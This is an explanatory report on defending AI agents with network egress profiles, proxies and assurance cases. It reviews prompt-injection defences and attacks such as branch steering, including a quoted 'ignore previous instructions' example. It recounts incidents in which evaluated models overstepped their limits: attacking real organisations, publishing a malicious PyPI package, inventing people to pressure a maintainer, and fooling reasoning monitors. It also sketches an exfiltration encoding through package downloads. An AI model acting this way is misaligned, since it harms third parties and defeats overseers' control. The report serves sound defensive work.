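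CaMeL's main weakness for open-ended work is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing what the agent will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner wrote a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in an earlier benchmark of agents with well-defined tools. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without separating planning from observation, the separated version completed 28% at the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

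The branches also created a weakness, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can place a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already includes dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the fake one and arrives at the attacker's site without receiving any new instructions.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a system that fixes the permitted destinations and operations for each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. In the paper's benchmark, branch steering succeeded in 94.4% of attempts against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with a separate planner, but never against COBRA. An attack counted as successful when a harmful action violated the constraints in force, so the result is better evidence that COBRA enforces its constraints than that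 its planner always writes the right ones.

COBRA's security also reduces the agent's capability somewhat. With Anthropic's Sonnet 5 both planning and reading the screen, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 desktop tasks, while the same model completed 51.0% without it. COBRA also restricts the agent to sites that the user's request designates as trusted, plus a maintained list of common infrastructure, unless a site's operations have been described for it. This works for a request like "comment on this GitLab issue", but not for "find a better date library", because nobody can list in advance the hosts the agent will need.

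### Limiting operations

Some agents use familiar websites in unpredictable ways. Listing the host is then easy but offers little protection, because the same site may let a user read a comment, delete a project and add an access key. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) addresses this problem for agents that use a browser. Almost every click with a lasting effect ends in an HTTP request to the website, and the request shows what the click does. A rule about the clicks themselves would be useless, because a click at the same position can do different things on different pages.

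ceLLMate relies on an "agent sitemap", a file in which a website's developers match requests to named actions. On Amazon, for instance, a POST to a certain checkout address would be "PlaceOrder". Developers or other trusted parties also write a set of policies, such as allowing purchases up to a chosen amount. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the fewest policies that the task needs. It sees only the task and the policies, so text on a web page can't influence it. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension then checks every request. The extension can also count requests, because otherwise an agent with a $50 limit could place two orders for $49.

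Meng and colleagues tested the selection step on 209 shopping, travel and software development tasks. All three models chose exactly the right policies for at least 94% of the tasks in each category. In a separate test on GitLab, a code-hosting system, they wrote scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks, which included deleting projects and registering the attacker's access keys. Pages took 7% to 15% longer to load.

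Zingrillo and colleagues compared restricting hosts with restricting operations, using sitemaps from ceLLMate. In 14 of 19 attacks, the attacker wanted the agent to misuse the site it was already working on. All 14 succeeded when COBRA restricted only the host, and none did when it also used the sitemaps to restrict operations. In one, the user had asked the agent to comment on a GitLab issue, and the hidden instruction was to create a deploy key, a credential for accessing the code.

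Few websites publish such sitemaps. Zingrillo and colleagues suggest that sites funded by advertising may prefer human visitors, which would give them a reason not to. They built a crawler that drafts sitemaps automatically, but its drafts contained every necessary operation for only 18 of 25 website tasks. ceLLMate also doesn't check the content of a permitted comment or track whether private data went into it. It refuses tasks that don't name a website, so an agent told to "purchase a coffee maker" gets no permissions.

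The library agent would be refused for the same reason, but it can work under a much cruder restriction that requires no sitemap. It only reads, so a proxy that decrypts its traffic can limit it to GET requests on every site. This prevents it from posting comments and submitting most forms, although it can still send data in the URLs it requests.

### Temporary permissions and human approval

If an agent needs something new partway through a task, the company can grant permission for that task alone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving each task its own token, which the agent's software exchanges for short-lived credentials, each for one resource and action. When a legitimate task needs more than its original scope allows, the agent should pause until a person or a policy check approves or rejects a wider scope. The paper also recommends a register of approved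 tools, so that an agent can't use a tool merely because it has found it.

Permissions also have to end. The *Balkanization* survey describes PORTICO, a system designed to prevent "lingering authority", in which a permission granted for one part of a task outlasts that part. PORTICO issues temporary tokens and withdraws them as soon as the subtask ends. For example, the library agent might need an hour's access to documentation that a supplier keeps behind a login, and would lose it when it moved on to the next candidate. A sub-agent could start with a subset of its parent's permissions and lose them when the parent does.

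A short-lived permission limits how long an attacker can act, but the attacker may need only one request to steal a key. OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent may not cancel tokens it has already received, so those must be revoked separately. Somebody still has to decide whether to grant each permission. In Progent's tests, only a small share of policy updates involved a request for more access, but a browsing agent might encounter a new host every minute.

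A person can make these decisions if they are few and clear. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that asking is disruptive or ineffective for background work. For the library agent, it would make more sense for the developer to approve the question before the run and be asked again only if the agent tries to log in somewhere or submit a form.

OpenAI's guide gives an example of a decision that needs human review. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. The guide recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because they would learn very little from the name of a familiar service.

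### Combining fixed rules with context

Tran and colleagues' August 2026 proposal combines several of these mechanisms. Fixed rules about destinations can't stop an agent from sending too much information to an approved one. Rules about context could, but most current systems put them in the prompt, so the agent has to enforce them itself. The proposal moves both kinds of rule outside the agent.

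Each agent gets a "sidecar", a separate program that intercepts all its messages, tool calls and network requests. A central service, which the agents can't reach, writes the rules and distributes them to the sidecars. When an agent tries to do something, its sidecar sorts the request by type and risk. Simple cases go to a component that applies fixed rules, such as permissions and rate limits. Cases that depend on context go to a second component, which evaluates the sensitivity of the data, the agent's role, the user's intent, the current task and the agent's recent actions. The sidecar then allows, changes or refuses the request, or refers it to a person.

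Tran and colleagues take the vocabulary for their rules about circumstances from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting. A norm specifies the roles of the sender and recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may pass. If the theory is extended from people to companies, the library agent may send a search service the name of a public library to answer a developer's question, but not a list of the company's unpatched servers. The sender, recipient and purpose are the same in both cases, so a list of hosts would treat the two messages alike.

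Tran and colleagues present this as a reference design, report no tests of it, and list several limits. An attacker who controls what the agent reports about its situation could mislead the component that judges context. The sidecar can't see what an outside service does with data after receiving it. The design covers only outgoing traffic, and extending it to incoming traffic would be much harder, since a malicious sender can hide or falsify the information on which the rules depend. Fixed rules work well when the company knows its agents and workflows in advance, but the objection concerns cases where it doesn't. If agents' roles change during a task, the central service has to keep reassessing their permissions, and Tran and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently.

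### Messages between agents

A developer may not know in advance which other companies' agents an agent will negotiate with, but may still know what they should discuss. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) uses this knowledge to protect a personal assistant that arranges travel, housing or insurance with outside agents.

One firewall handles incoming messages. A language model converts each message into a fixed set of fields, such as the type of room and the price per night. Ordinary software then checks every field and discards anything that isn't in that set or has the wrong type. It also replaces names with labels, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" would reach the assistant as "hotel_3". Attackers may fool the language model, but the software still checks its output.

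The other firewall sits between the assistant and the user's personal data, and makes the data less precise before passing it on, for instance by replacing a home address with "the Paris area". It never receives the outside agent's messages, so they can't cause it to reveal more. A language model wrote the rules for both firewalls from example conversations.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the design with 864 attacks. Without the firewalls, GPT-5 gave up the targeted private information in 84.7% of the privacy attacks and did what the attacker wanted in 60.4% of the others. With both firewalls, these rates fell to 10.2% and 3.4%. The travel conversations show what each firewall contributed:

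| Protection for GPT-5 | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Less precise personal data only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Converted messages only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The difference between 1.1% and 3.3% is within the margin of error. The assistant's travel plans were usually as good as before or better, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's plans covered slightly fewer of the user's requirements.

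About three-quarters of the remaining security failures involved outside agents steering the user's choices, mainly by offering insurance the user didn't need. Such an offer fits the permitted fields, as would a false price. Several imprecise facts can also identify a person when combined. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that a general search tool can't restrict language in this way because it has to read ordinary text. The library agent therefore can't put this firewall between itself and the web, but it can put one between the half that browses and the half that has the private code. The browsing half would fill in a form with fixed fields, and the other half would see only the form.

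### The case for fixing the model

Some researchers think these measures leave the real fault in place, which is that language models usually receive instructions and data in a single input. *StruQ* (2024) calls this "unsafe-by-design" and compares prompt injection to an old weakness in databases, where programs mixed commands and data in one string and attackers could insert their own commands. Programmers solved this with prepared statements, which send the commands and the data separately. *StruQ* proposes giving the model its instructions and its data as two separate inputs and training it to follow only the instructions. A related approach, the instruction hierarchy, trains models to distinguish several levels of authority, from the system's instructions down to the output of tools.

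A model that reliably ignored hidden instructions would protect an agent with open-ended destinations on every website, including ones nobody had thought of, without making the agent less useful. There are signs of progress. When Meng and colleagues repeated a set of published attacks, fewer than 17% succeeded against OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7% against the other models they tested. OpenAI tested its products' instructions and checks after the Hugging Face attack and found that better harnesses also help.

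But Meng and colleagues repeated attacks that were fixed in advance, and real attackers adapt. SC Media cites a study in which human attackers got past all 12 defences tested. It also reports that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern, so many companies would have to rely on simpler controls anyway. Meta treats its rule as a temporary measure until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

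Tran and colleagues apply the end-to-end argument, a network design principle that people often cite as a reason to keep controls out of the network. They take it to mean that a function belongs at the endpoints when only the endpoints can perform it completely. An agent that attackers can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks, so on this reading the control belongs outside the agent. OpenAI's guide gives the model and harness a role in planning and asking for help, but says that advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

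Training is worth having because it is the only one of these defences that works as well on unforeseen websites as on expected ones. But a company can't confirm before a run that the training will work, so it still has to decide what the agent could reach if the training failed.

### A profile for the library agent

The company can make that decision without knowing which websites the agent will visit. It splits the agent into two parts that run in separate containers, with a form between them:

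| Field | Part that browses | Part that compares |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed destinations | Model vendor, search service | Model vendor |
| Other destinations | Public websites whose addresses came from a search result or a page already read | None |
| Operations on those websites | GET requests only, with no logins | None |
| Data sent | The developer's question and search terms, written as if public | Source code, to the model vendor only |
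| Data received | Untrusted text, which it may not run as code | The completed form and a copy of the repository |
| Credentials | None in the container; the proxy adds the keys for the two fixed destinations | None in the container; the proxy adds the model vendor's key |
| Limits | 300 pages and two hours | One hour |
| New tools and sub-agents | No new tools; sub-agents share the same limits | None |
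| Owner | Development | Development |

The form has fields for the package's name, licence, latest release date and supported Python versions. Ordinary software checks that the package exists in the registry and that the other fields have the right format. The part that compares packages then writes a plain-text report for the developer.

The proxy can enforce most of the limits in this table. It can refuse a POST request, a connection to the cloud metadata address or any page after the 300th, and each refusal is worth investigating as a departure from expected behaviour. It can't detect whether a search term reveals something confidential, so the developer has to check the question before the run. Monitoring is also weaker than for the bug-fixing agent, because contact with an unfamiliar host is normal for this one.

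The profile does not protect the agent from bad advice. An attacker could publish a malicious package and several pages praising it, and the agent might recommend the package without breaking any rule. If the developer accepted the recommendation, the bug-fixing agent would download the package through its own permitted connection to the registry. A developer should therefore examine any recommended package before adding it to the company's code.

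## Incidents in which permitted traffic was left undefined

The library agent's profile leaves the host field open but restricts almost everything else. In AISI's July 2026 incident, in which 10 of 122 test runs led to unsanctioned actions, the host field was also open, but nothing else limited the agents' internet traffic.

### Open internet access at the AI Security Institute

The institute was testing how well models can attack computer networks. It ran seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. A cyber range is a simulated network where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. The agents had internet access, but nobody had told them what they must not do there. The law firm Pinsent Masons also quotes this point from the technical report.

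AISI gives two reasons for the open access. The first was to let agents download the tools they needed, which requires access to a few package registries and read access to code hosts. The second was to give models the same conditions as a capable human attacker, which requires access to nearly the whole internet. Defining the permitted traffic would have forced the staff to choose between these two levels of access.

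Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs included at least one such action. In the worst run, an agent mistook a real open-source project for part of the exercise and submitted malicious code to it. It then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

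The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. According to a diagram from the technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent briefly had access to that environment.

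General monitoring flagged the Tor traffic three days after the behaviour began. Staff then started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. According to AISI, monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the traffic sooner.

If the purpose was to download tools, an enforced profile would probably have prevented the worst of this. Each serious action required the agent to submit something, such as a registration form, a code change, an email or a file, and a proxy that permitted only downloads would have blocked these submissions. The agent might have looked for another way out, as OpenAI's agents did through their package repository. If the purpose was to match a human attacker's conditions, the profile would have been much wider and prevented less. It could still have required an alert whenever an agent created an account or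 posted something, while allowing agents to read any site. Those alerts would have shortened the incident, perhaps by days.

Willison was most surprised that the agents ran without any network sandboxing, but AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Giving each profile of expected network behaviour an owner and a review date is a simple remedy for this kind of mistake.

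AISI is building fine-grained controls into its cyber ranges. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI is also adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run, as well as checks to confirm that each task can be solved by the intended route. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led agents to conclude that the task could not be solved that way. On 1 October, AISI (2026) published an update on its security changes and the work that remains.

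### Whether telling the agents would have been enough

The institute published the exact prompt, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done for their own incidents. After reading it, Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. If so, better wording might have been enough without a firewall.

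The institute's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), tested something close to this. The researchers replayed the worst run in a simulation with no internet access, starting just before the agent submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, a harness periodically replaces the model's history with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

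An explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than facts from which the model could have inferred one, which is good evidence for stating limits in the agent's instructions. But the prohibition still failed 3 times in 25 (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 31%), which is far too often for it to be the only barrier. Järviniemi and colleagues note that scope instructions would usually be in the system or user prompt, where the model might give them more weight.

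The second experiment used 100 simulated hacking exercises, each of which specified the target in scope. Mythos 5 still tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but this difference is hard to interpret because they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment.

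When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason they gave in their reasoning was a practical obstacle, not that the attack was out of scope. In one simulated run, the stated scope did not stop Mythos 5, but it almost entirely abandoned its plan because an ordinary egress rule blocked outgoing email and it could not pass the human-verification test to create a GitHub account.

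The original exercise also had a list of excluded targets. In a few replies, Mythos 5 cited the maintainer's absence from such a list as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues reject this inference because nobody would think to name an unrelated stranger on an exclusion list. A list of permitted targets avoids this problem because any target not on it is off limits.

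### Internet access that nobody knew about

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

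All three incidents occurred in hacking exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but did not limit where the model could look for the hidden data. The model did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

In the first incident, the exercise's fictional company had the same name as a real website. Over four runs, Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised in every run that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the model then used. In the third,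 an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the target was real, but usually kept going when Anthropic later reran it from points in the transcript.

None of the victims had reported anything. PyPI's security systems removed the package, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, about three months earlier.

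Anthropic (2026) reported in September that its first search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. The corrected total is four incidents in seven runs.

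Anthropic had defined the expected traffic in these exercises as none, but it had told only the model, and nobody had checked that the environment matched. Repeating the definition in another document would not have helped. A profile that both companies had to approve would probably have exposed the misunderstanding, and a single attempt to load an outside web page from the test machine would have exposed the open connection.

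Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the agent's instructions in the first scenario included the target's internal addresses. Anthropic says no prompt stated which systems were in scope. Both can be true, because giving an agent its target's address does not rule out other targets. Irregular had checked whether the fictional name belonged to a real company but missed the little-known website. It now intends to repeat such checks before each run, because someone can register a matching domain after the exercise is written.

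Anthropic's explanation has also changed. In July, it thought that Claude would probably not have used the internet if the prompt had clearly stated the scope, and that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and it regretted relying on what they said about themselves. When Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. A clearer prompt might therefore have prevented the first incident but not the second.

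The second incident also shows an advantage of monitoring the network. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A proxy that compares destinations with a profile avoids this error because it does not use the model's reasoning. If the profile lists only the model vendor, a connection to PyPI departs from it.

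Irregular says it missed the problem in its logs because the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of legitimate attacks that ordinary monitoring flags as suspicious. Checking destinations would have been much easier, because any connection to a machine outside the exercise is unexpected.

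Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its new rules for testing models without their usual safeguards resemble a very short profile. By default, the environment may connect only to the model's own API, and someone must verify this before every evaluation. The prompt must state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment. The monitoring software is given the same scope, and it alerts a person and ends the exercise if a run goes outside it.

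### Missing egress controls in company agents

The NVIDIA AI Red Team's findings come from agents that companies use for everyday work, mostly ones employees reach through a chat window. The agents the team could exploit tended to have the same four weaknesses: anyone on the internal network could use the agent, its tools could run arbitrary code, nothing restricted its outgoing connections, and it could read passwords and access tokens in plain text.

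The weaknesses make one another worse. Someone who can talk to the agent can get it to run code, the code can read the credentials, and an open network lets the attacker send them out or connect directly to the machine. According to NVIDIA, tight egress rules forced its testers to do everything through the agent. They had to keep it cooperative, get past filters on its output and start again whenever it began refusing. This slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable.

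Egress rules did not always stop the testers, who often persuaded agents to reveal credentials in the chat, a channel the rules had to leave open. A list of permitted hosts would not have prevented this. A full profile of expected traffic includes an entry for the chat channel and the data it may carry, which might have prompted someone to ask why the agent could see credentials. The solution would still have been to remove the credentials from the agent's environment.

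NVIDIA gives no figures for how many agents it tested, how many had each weakness or how much the egress rules slowed its team. It also has a commercial interest, since it recommends its own OpenShell as one way to isolate an agent. However, the advice to deny connections by default is standard, and teams can follow it with other products.

### Five kinds of gap

These cases reveal five gaps. The first two in the table are causes and the other three are consequences.

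| Gap | Where it appeared | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owned the traffic | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines were online | A named owner, and approval of the profile by both companies |
| Staff kept an unsafe default | AISI's cyber ranges had open internet access; NVIDIA found agents with no egress controls | Default-deny, with a written reason and a review date for each exception |
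| Outside access spoiled test results | Claude attacked a real company instead of the fictional target | A connection test before each run, and the removal of affected runs from the results |
| Third parties suffered harm or the risk of it | Claude took credentials and data from real organisations; AISI's agents tried to deceive a maintainer | Enforcement outside the agent |
| Attribution was slow | Anthropic found a January incident in August | Network logs that identify the run, compared with the profile |

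Spoiled test results get less attention than the attacks, but they matter to anyone who relies on the tests. If an agent breaks into a poorly defended real website, the run does not measure whether it could have broken into the simulated one. The Hugging Face attack had a similar problem, because the agents were trying to cheat.

A written profile helps least with slow attribution, because it can indicate which records deserve attention but cannot replace records that nobody kept. Tracing ROME's traffic and examining Qwen's upload attempt both depended on good records.

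In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues instead that the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents. He points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out, earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta were online by accident, and AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. He is right that anyone watching AISI's worst run would have recognised the malicious code without consulting a profile. But Irregular's logs were already full of attacks, and monitoring an exercise like that only works if someone has first defined which attacks are in scope.

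In the same article, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute blames the people who gave capable agents the tools and access to cause harm. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, is more worried about the models, because agents from several developers chose routes their operators had not authorised. Restricting agents' network access directly addresses Mitchell's concern. It also limits the damage from the unauthorised actions that worry Hobbhahn, but does not make them less common.

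### How strong the evidence is

Most of the evidence comes from unusual tests. AISI and Anthropic had asked models to hack, with the misuse filters off, and sometimes no solution was available. Anthropic later calculated that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the company's three main incidents. These cases are therefore little evidence of how often an ordinary agent, such as the bug-fixing one, would attack strangers. NVIDIA's agents were more typical, but professional attackers were trying to exploit them.

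The incidents are also not independent. When only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues have since listed further incidents involving models from Meta and Google. But Irregular reports that the scenario with the clashing company name affected several of its customers, so more than one disclosure may come from the same badly chosen name and the same open connection. The AISI runs were also connected because some agents used accounts that others had left behind.

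Larger collections of incidents have the same problems. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events disclosed since 2022. Of these, 92 describe failures with no attacker, and 87 of those involved real harm. People seldom publish harmless failures, so this proportion does not show how often failures without attackers cause harm. Companies also seldom report controls that worked, and for 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show how any control performed. Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates or the effectiveness of controls, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

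The missing denominator is a serious problem for the argument for profiles. If 95% of deployments have no profile, about 95% of incidents will occur in those deployments even if profiles have no effect. A long list of incidents without profiles therefore cannot show that profiles work. Anthropic's review does include a denominator. It counted six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, although the fourth incident shows that this count was incomplete.

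None of these accounts compares similar deployments with and without an enforced profile. The replays by Järviniemi and colleagues come closest because they change only what the model reads, but they test instructions rather than network rules. NVIDIA's testers encountered agents with and without egress controls, but the agents also differed in other ways, and NVIDIA published no measurements.

A proper comparison would give the same agent the same tasks, randomly assign an enforced profile to half the runs, and record both the harmful connections and the tasks completed. The number of runs needed depends on how often incidents occur. By the calculation used earlier for clean test runs, 13 independent runs without an incident would suggest a rate below the 21% that AISI saw with Mythos 5. Suggesting a rate below the one in Anthropic's first review would take about 70,000 such runs. It would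 therefore make sense to start with simulated tasks that often provoke incidents, and to use ordinary work mainly to measure how many legitimate tasks the profile blocks.

Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for profiles depends mostly on how the controls work. A proxy that blocks uploads would have stopped the AISI agent's pull request, whatever the model's motives were, and an outbound connection test would have found the open path at Irregular. Those conclusions don't require a large sample, but these incidents can't show how often a profile would prevent harm in ordinary companies or how much useful work it would block.

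## The place of the network profile in security assurance

A company deploying an agent today can't wait for that experiment, so it has to argue from how its controls work. Engineers call the result an assurance case, which starts with a claim about the system, uses an argument to break it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence, such as a test result, to each. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written similar cases for their regulators. For agents, the main benefit is that a reader can see which sub-claims lack evidence.

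### An argument for the bug-fixing agent

Suppose a customer asks the company to show that its bug-fixing agent cannot send repository secrets to an unapproved party. "Repository secrets" are the private source code and any passwords or keys stored with it. An "unapproved party" is anyone the network profile doesn't list as a recipient of that data. "Cannot" should mean that the agent is unable to do this even if an attacker completely controls the model. If it meant only that the agent is unlikely to try, the whole case would depend on how the model behaves, which the company can't confirm before a run.

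The claim follows if all six of these sub-claims are true:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Does it depend on the profile? | Assumption left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaves the sandbox only through the proxy | Direct connections and DNS lookups fail | No | No unknown flaw lets code escape the sandbox |
| The proxy permits only requests that the profile covers | A comparison of the policy with the profile, and refused requests to undeclared addresses | Yes | The owners judged each destination correctly |
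| Permitted requests can't carry secrets to anyone else | A fake key planted in the code never appears where outsiders can read it | Yes | Testers tried the encodings an attacker would use |
| Approved recipients don't pass the data on | The search of indirect reach, supplier contracts and audit reports | Partly, because it names the recipients | Anthropic and GitHub suffer no breach |
| No credential within the agent's reach opens another route | A search of the sandbox, and a failed attempt to use the GitHub token on a second repository | Partly, because it names the credentials | GitHub enforces the token's limits |
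| The agent can't change the rules | Failed attempts to edit the policy or replace the proxy | No | Nobody has taken over an administrator's account |

Without a profile, the sub-claim about the proxy's rules would mean very little. The company could still test the proxy against its policy file, but this would only show that the proxy follows the file. The test would pass even with the mistyped `/**` path from the earlier example. The profile separately states what the policy ought to permit, so comparing the policy with the profile can expose the mistake.

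Writing the argument down also reveals a gap in the design. The company has moved test-log saving to a process outside the sandbox, and that process copies files out without using the proxy. The first sub-claim is therefore false as written. The tracker's notification to the harness is a smaller exception, because the harness sends back an acknowledgement. The company has to add both routes to the sub-claim and collect evidence for each. For example, it could check that the log-saving process can write to only one bucket and that only the development team can read that bucket.

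The package registry is another gap, because PyPI publishes download records that include each package's name and the time. An attacker could register 256 packages and have a malicious build script make the installer download them in an order that encodes a key. Each download would carry 8 bits, so 16 would be enough for a 128-bit key. The profile allows up to 100 requests to `pypi.org` in each run, and each download would look normal. The company could restrict the installer to packages that a developer has approved, which would stop the agent from downloading the attacker's. Otherwise, it has to state the exception in its claim.

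Confidence also falls as an argument gets longer. If the company is 95% sure of each of the six sub-claims and their errors are independent, it can be only 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% sure that all six are true. If the errors may be dependent, that confidence could be as low as 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 70%. If any sub-claim is false, the company can no longer rely on the argument to rule out theft of the code, though the theft may never happen.

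Improving the network profile can't supply the remaining evidence. Isolating the machine requires applying patches quickly and using a sandbox that limits the damage from a flaw. Credentials need narrow scopes and short lifetimes. Supplier security depends largely on other companies' audits, which the bug-fixing company can read but not repeat. The argument deliberately doesn't rely on the model behaving well, but a model that rarely attempts a theft would test the other controls less often. The model's behaviour matters much more for claims about the agent's work, such as the claim that it won't introduce a security hole into the code it fixes.

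### Testing the deployed rules

The company should first check that the agent can still do its job. This also matters for security, because people tend to switch off restrictions that break their work. The company can run the agent on bugs that developers have already fixed, chosen to use every entry in the inventory. If no run uses an entry, the entry's owner has to justify keeping it.

The company then tests what the rules block. It sets up a server at an address outside the profile, such as `canary.example.net`, and records everything the server receives. A script in the sandbox tries to send the server a harmless message through every channel. Each attempt carries a different number, so if one arrives, the company knows which channel it used. Some channels need a different target, because the risk there is that a message could reach a stranger's account at a permitted host.

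| Channel | What the script attempts | Where a leak would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Contact the test server's IP address over TCP and UDP | Test server |
| DNS | Look up a numbered name under the test domain | The domain's name server |
| Proxy | Request the test address from Git, the installer, the harness and Python | Test server |
| GitHub | Push a harmless file to another repository that the company owns | That repository |
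| Model vendor | Ask for a web search that would open a page on the test server | Test server |
| Continuous integration | Open a pull request whose tests contact the test server | Test server |
| Issue tracker | Post free text instead of the fixed status message | The customer's view of the report |
| Metadata service | Request the cloud credentials | The script's own output |

The company has to check the receiving end before it counts an error message in the sandbox as a pass, because a DNS lookup can fail after the name server has received the data. It also has to run the script from an ordinary laptop, where the attempts to contact the test server should succeed. Otherwise, the sandbox could look secure only because the test server was switched off.

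Rules that hold on a healthy system may not hold after a fault, as in the earlier cases of settings that failed silently. The company should therefore repeat the tests after restarting the container and the host, after stopping the proxy in the middle of a run, and after loading a policy file with a deliberate error. In every case, forbidden traffic should stay blocked, and needed traffic should resume once the component is working again. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends the same principle for agents in general, so that by default they stop and refer uncertain situations to a person.

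The number of times to repeat an attempt depends on the control. A proxy with fixed rules handles the same request the same way every time, so one attempt in each condition is usually enough. A language model that checks pull requests for secrets may catch a fake key once and miss it the next time. By the rule used earlier for test runs, the company would need about 60 attempts without a miss to conclude that the miss rate is below 5%. That conclusion would apply only to fake keys disguised in the ways the company had tested.

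### Outside testers

Staff who built a system tend to test the attacks they designed it to stop. An outside team can look for combinations of attacks that nobody at the company considered. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, in July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf.

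CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker remotely control the systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, though CyberScoop attributes this judgement to OpenAI's engineers. The testers then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, a form of prompt injection, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

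A review that examined the software and the model separately might have dismissed both flaws. The success rate also shows why testers should repeat an attack that fails. If attempts are independent, a single try would have missed this attack half the time, while five tries would all have failed only about 3% of the time.

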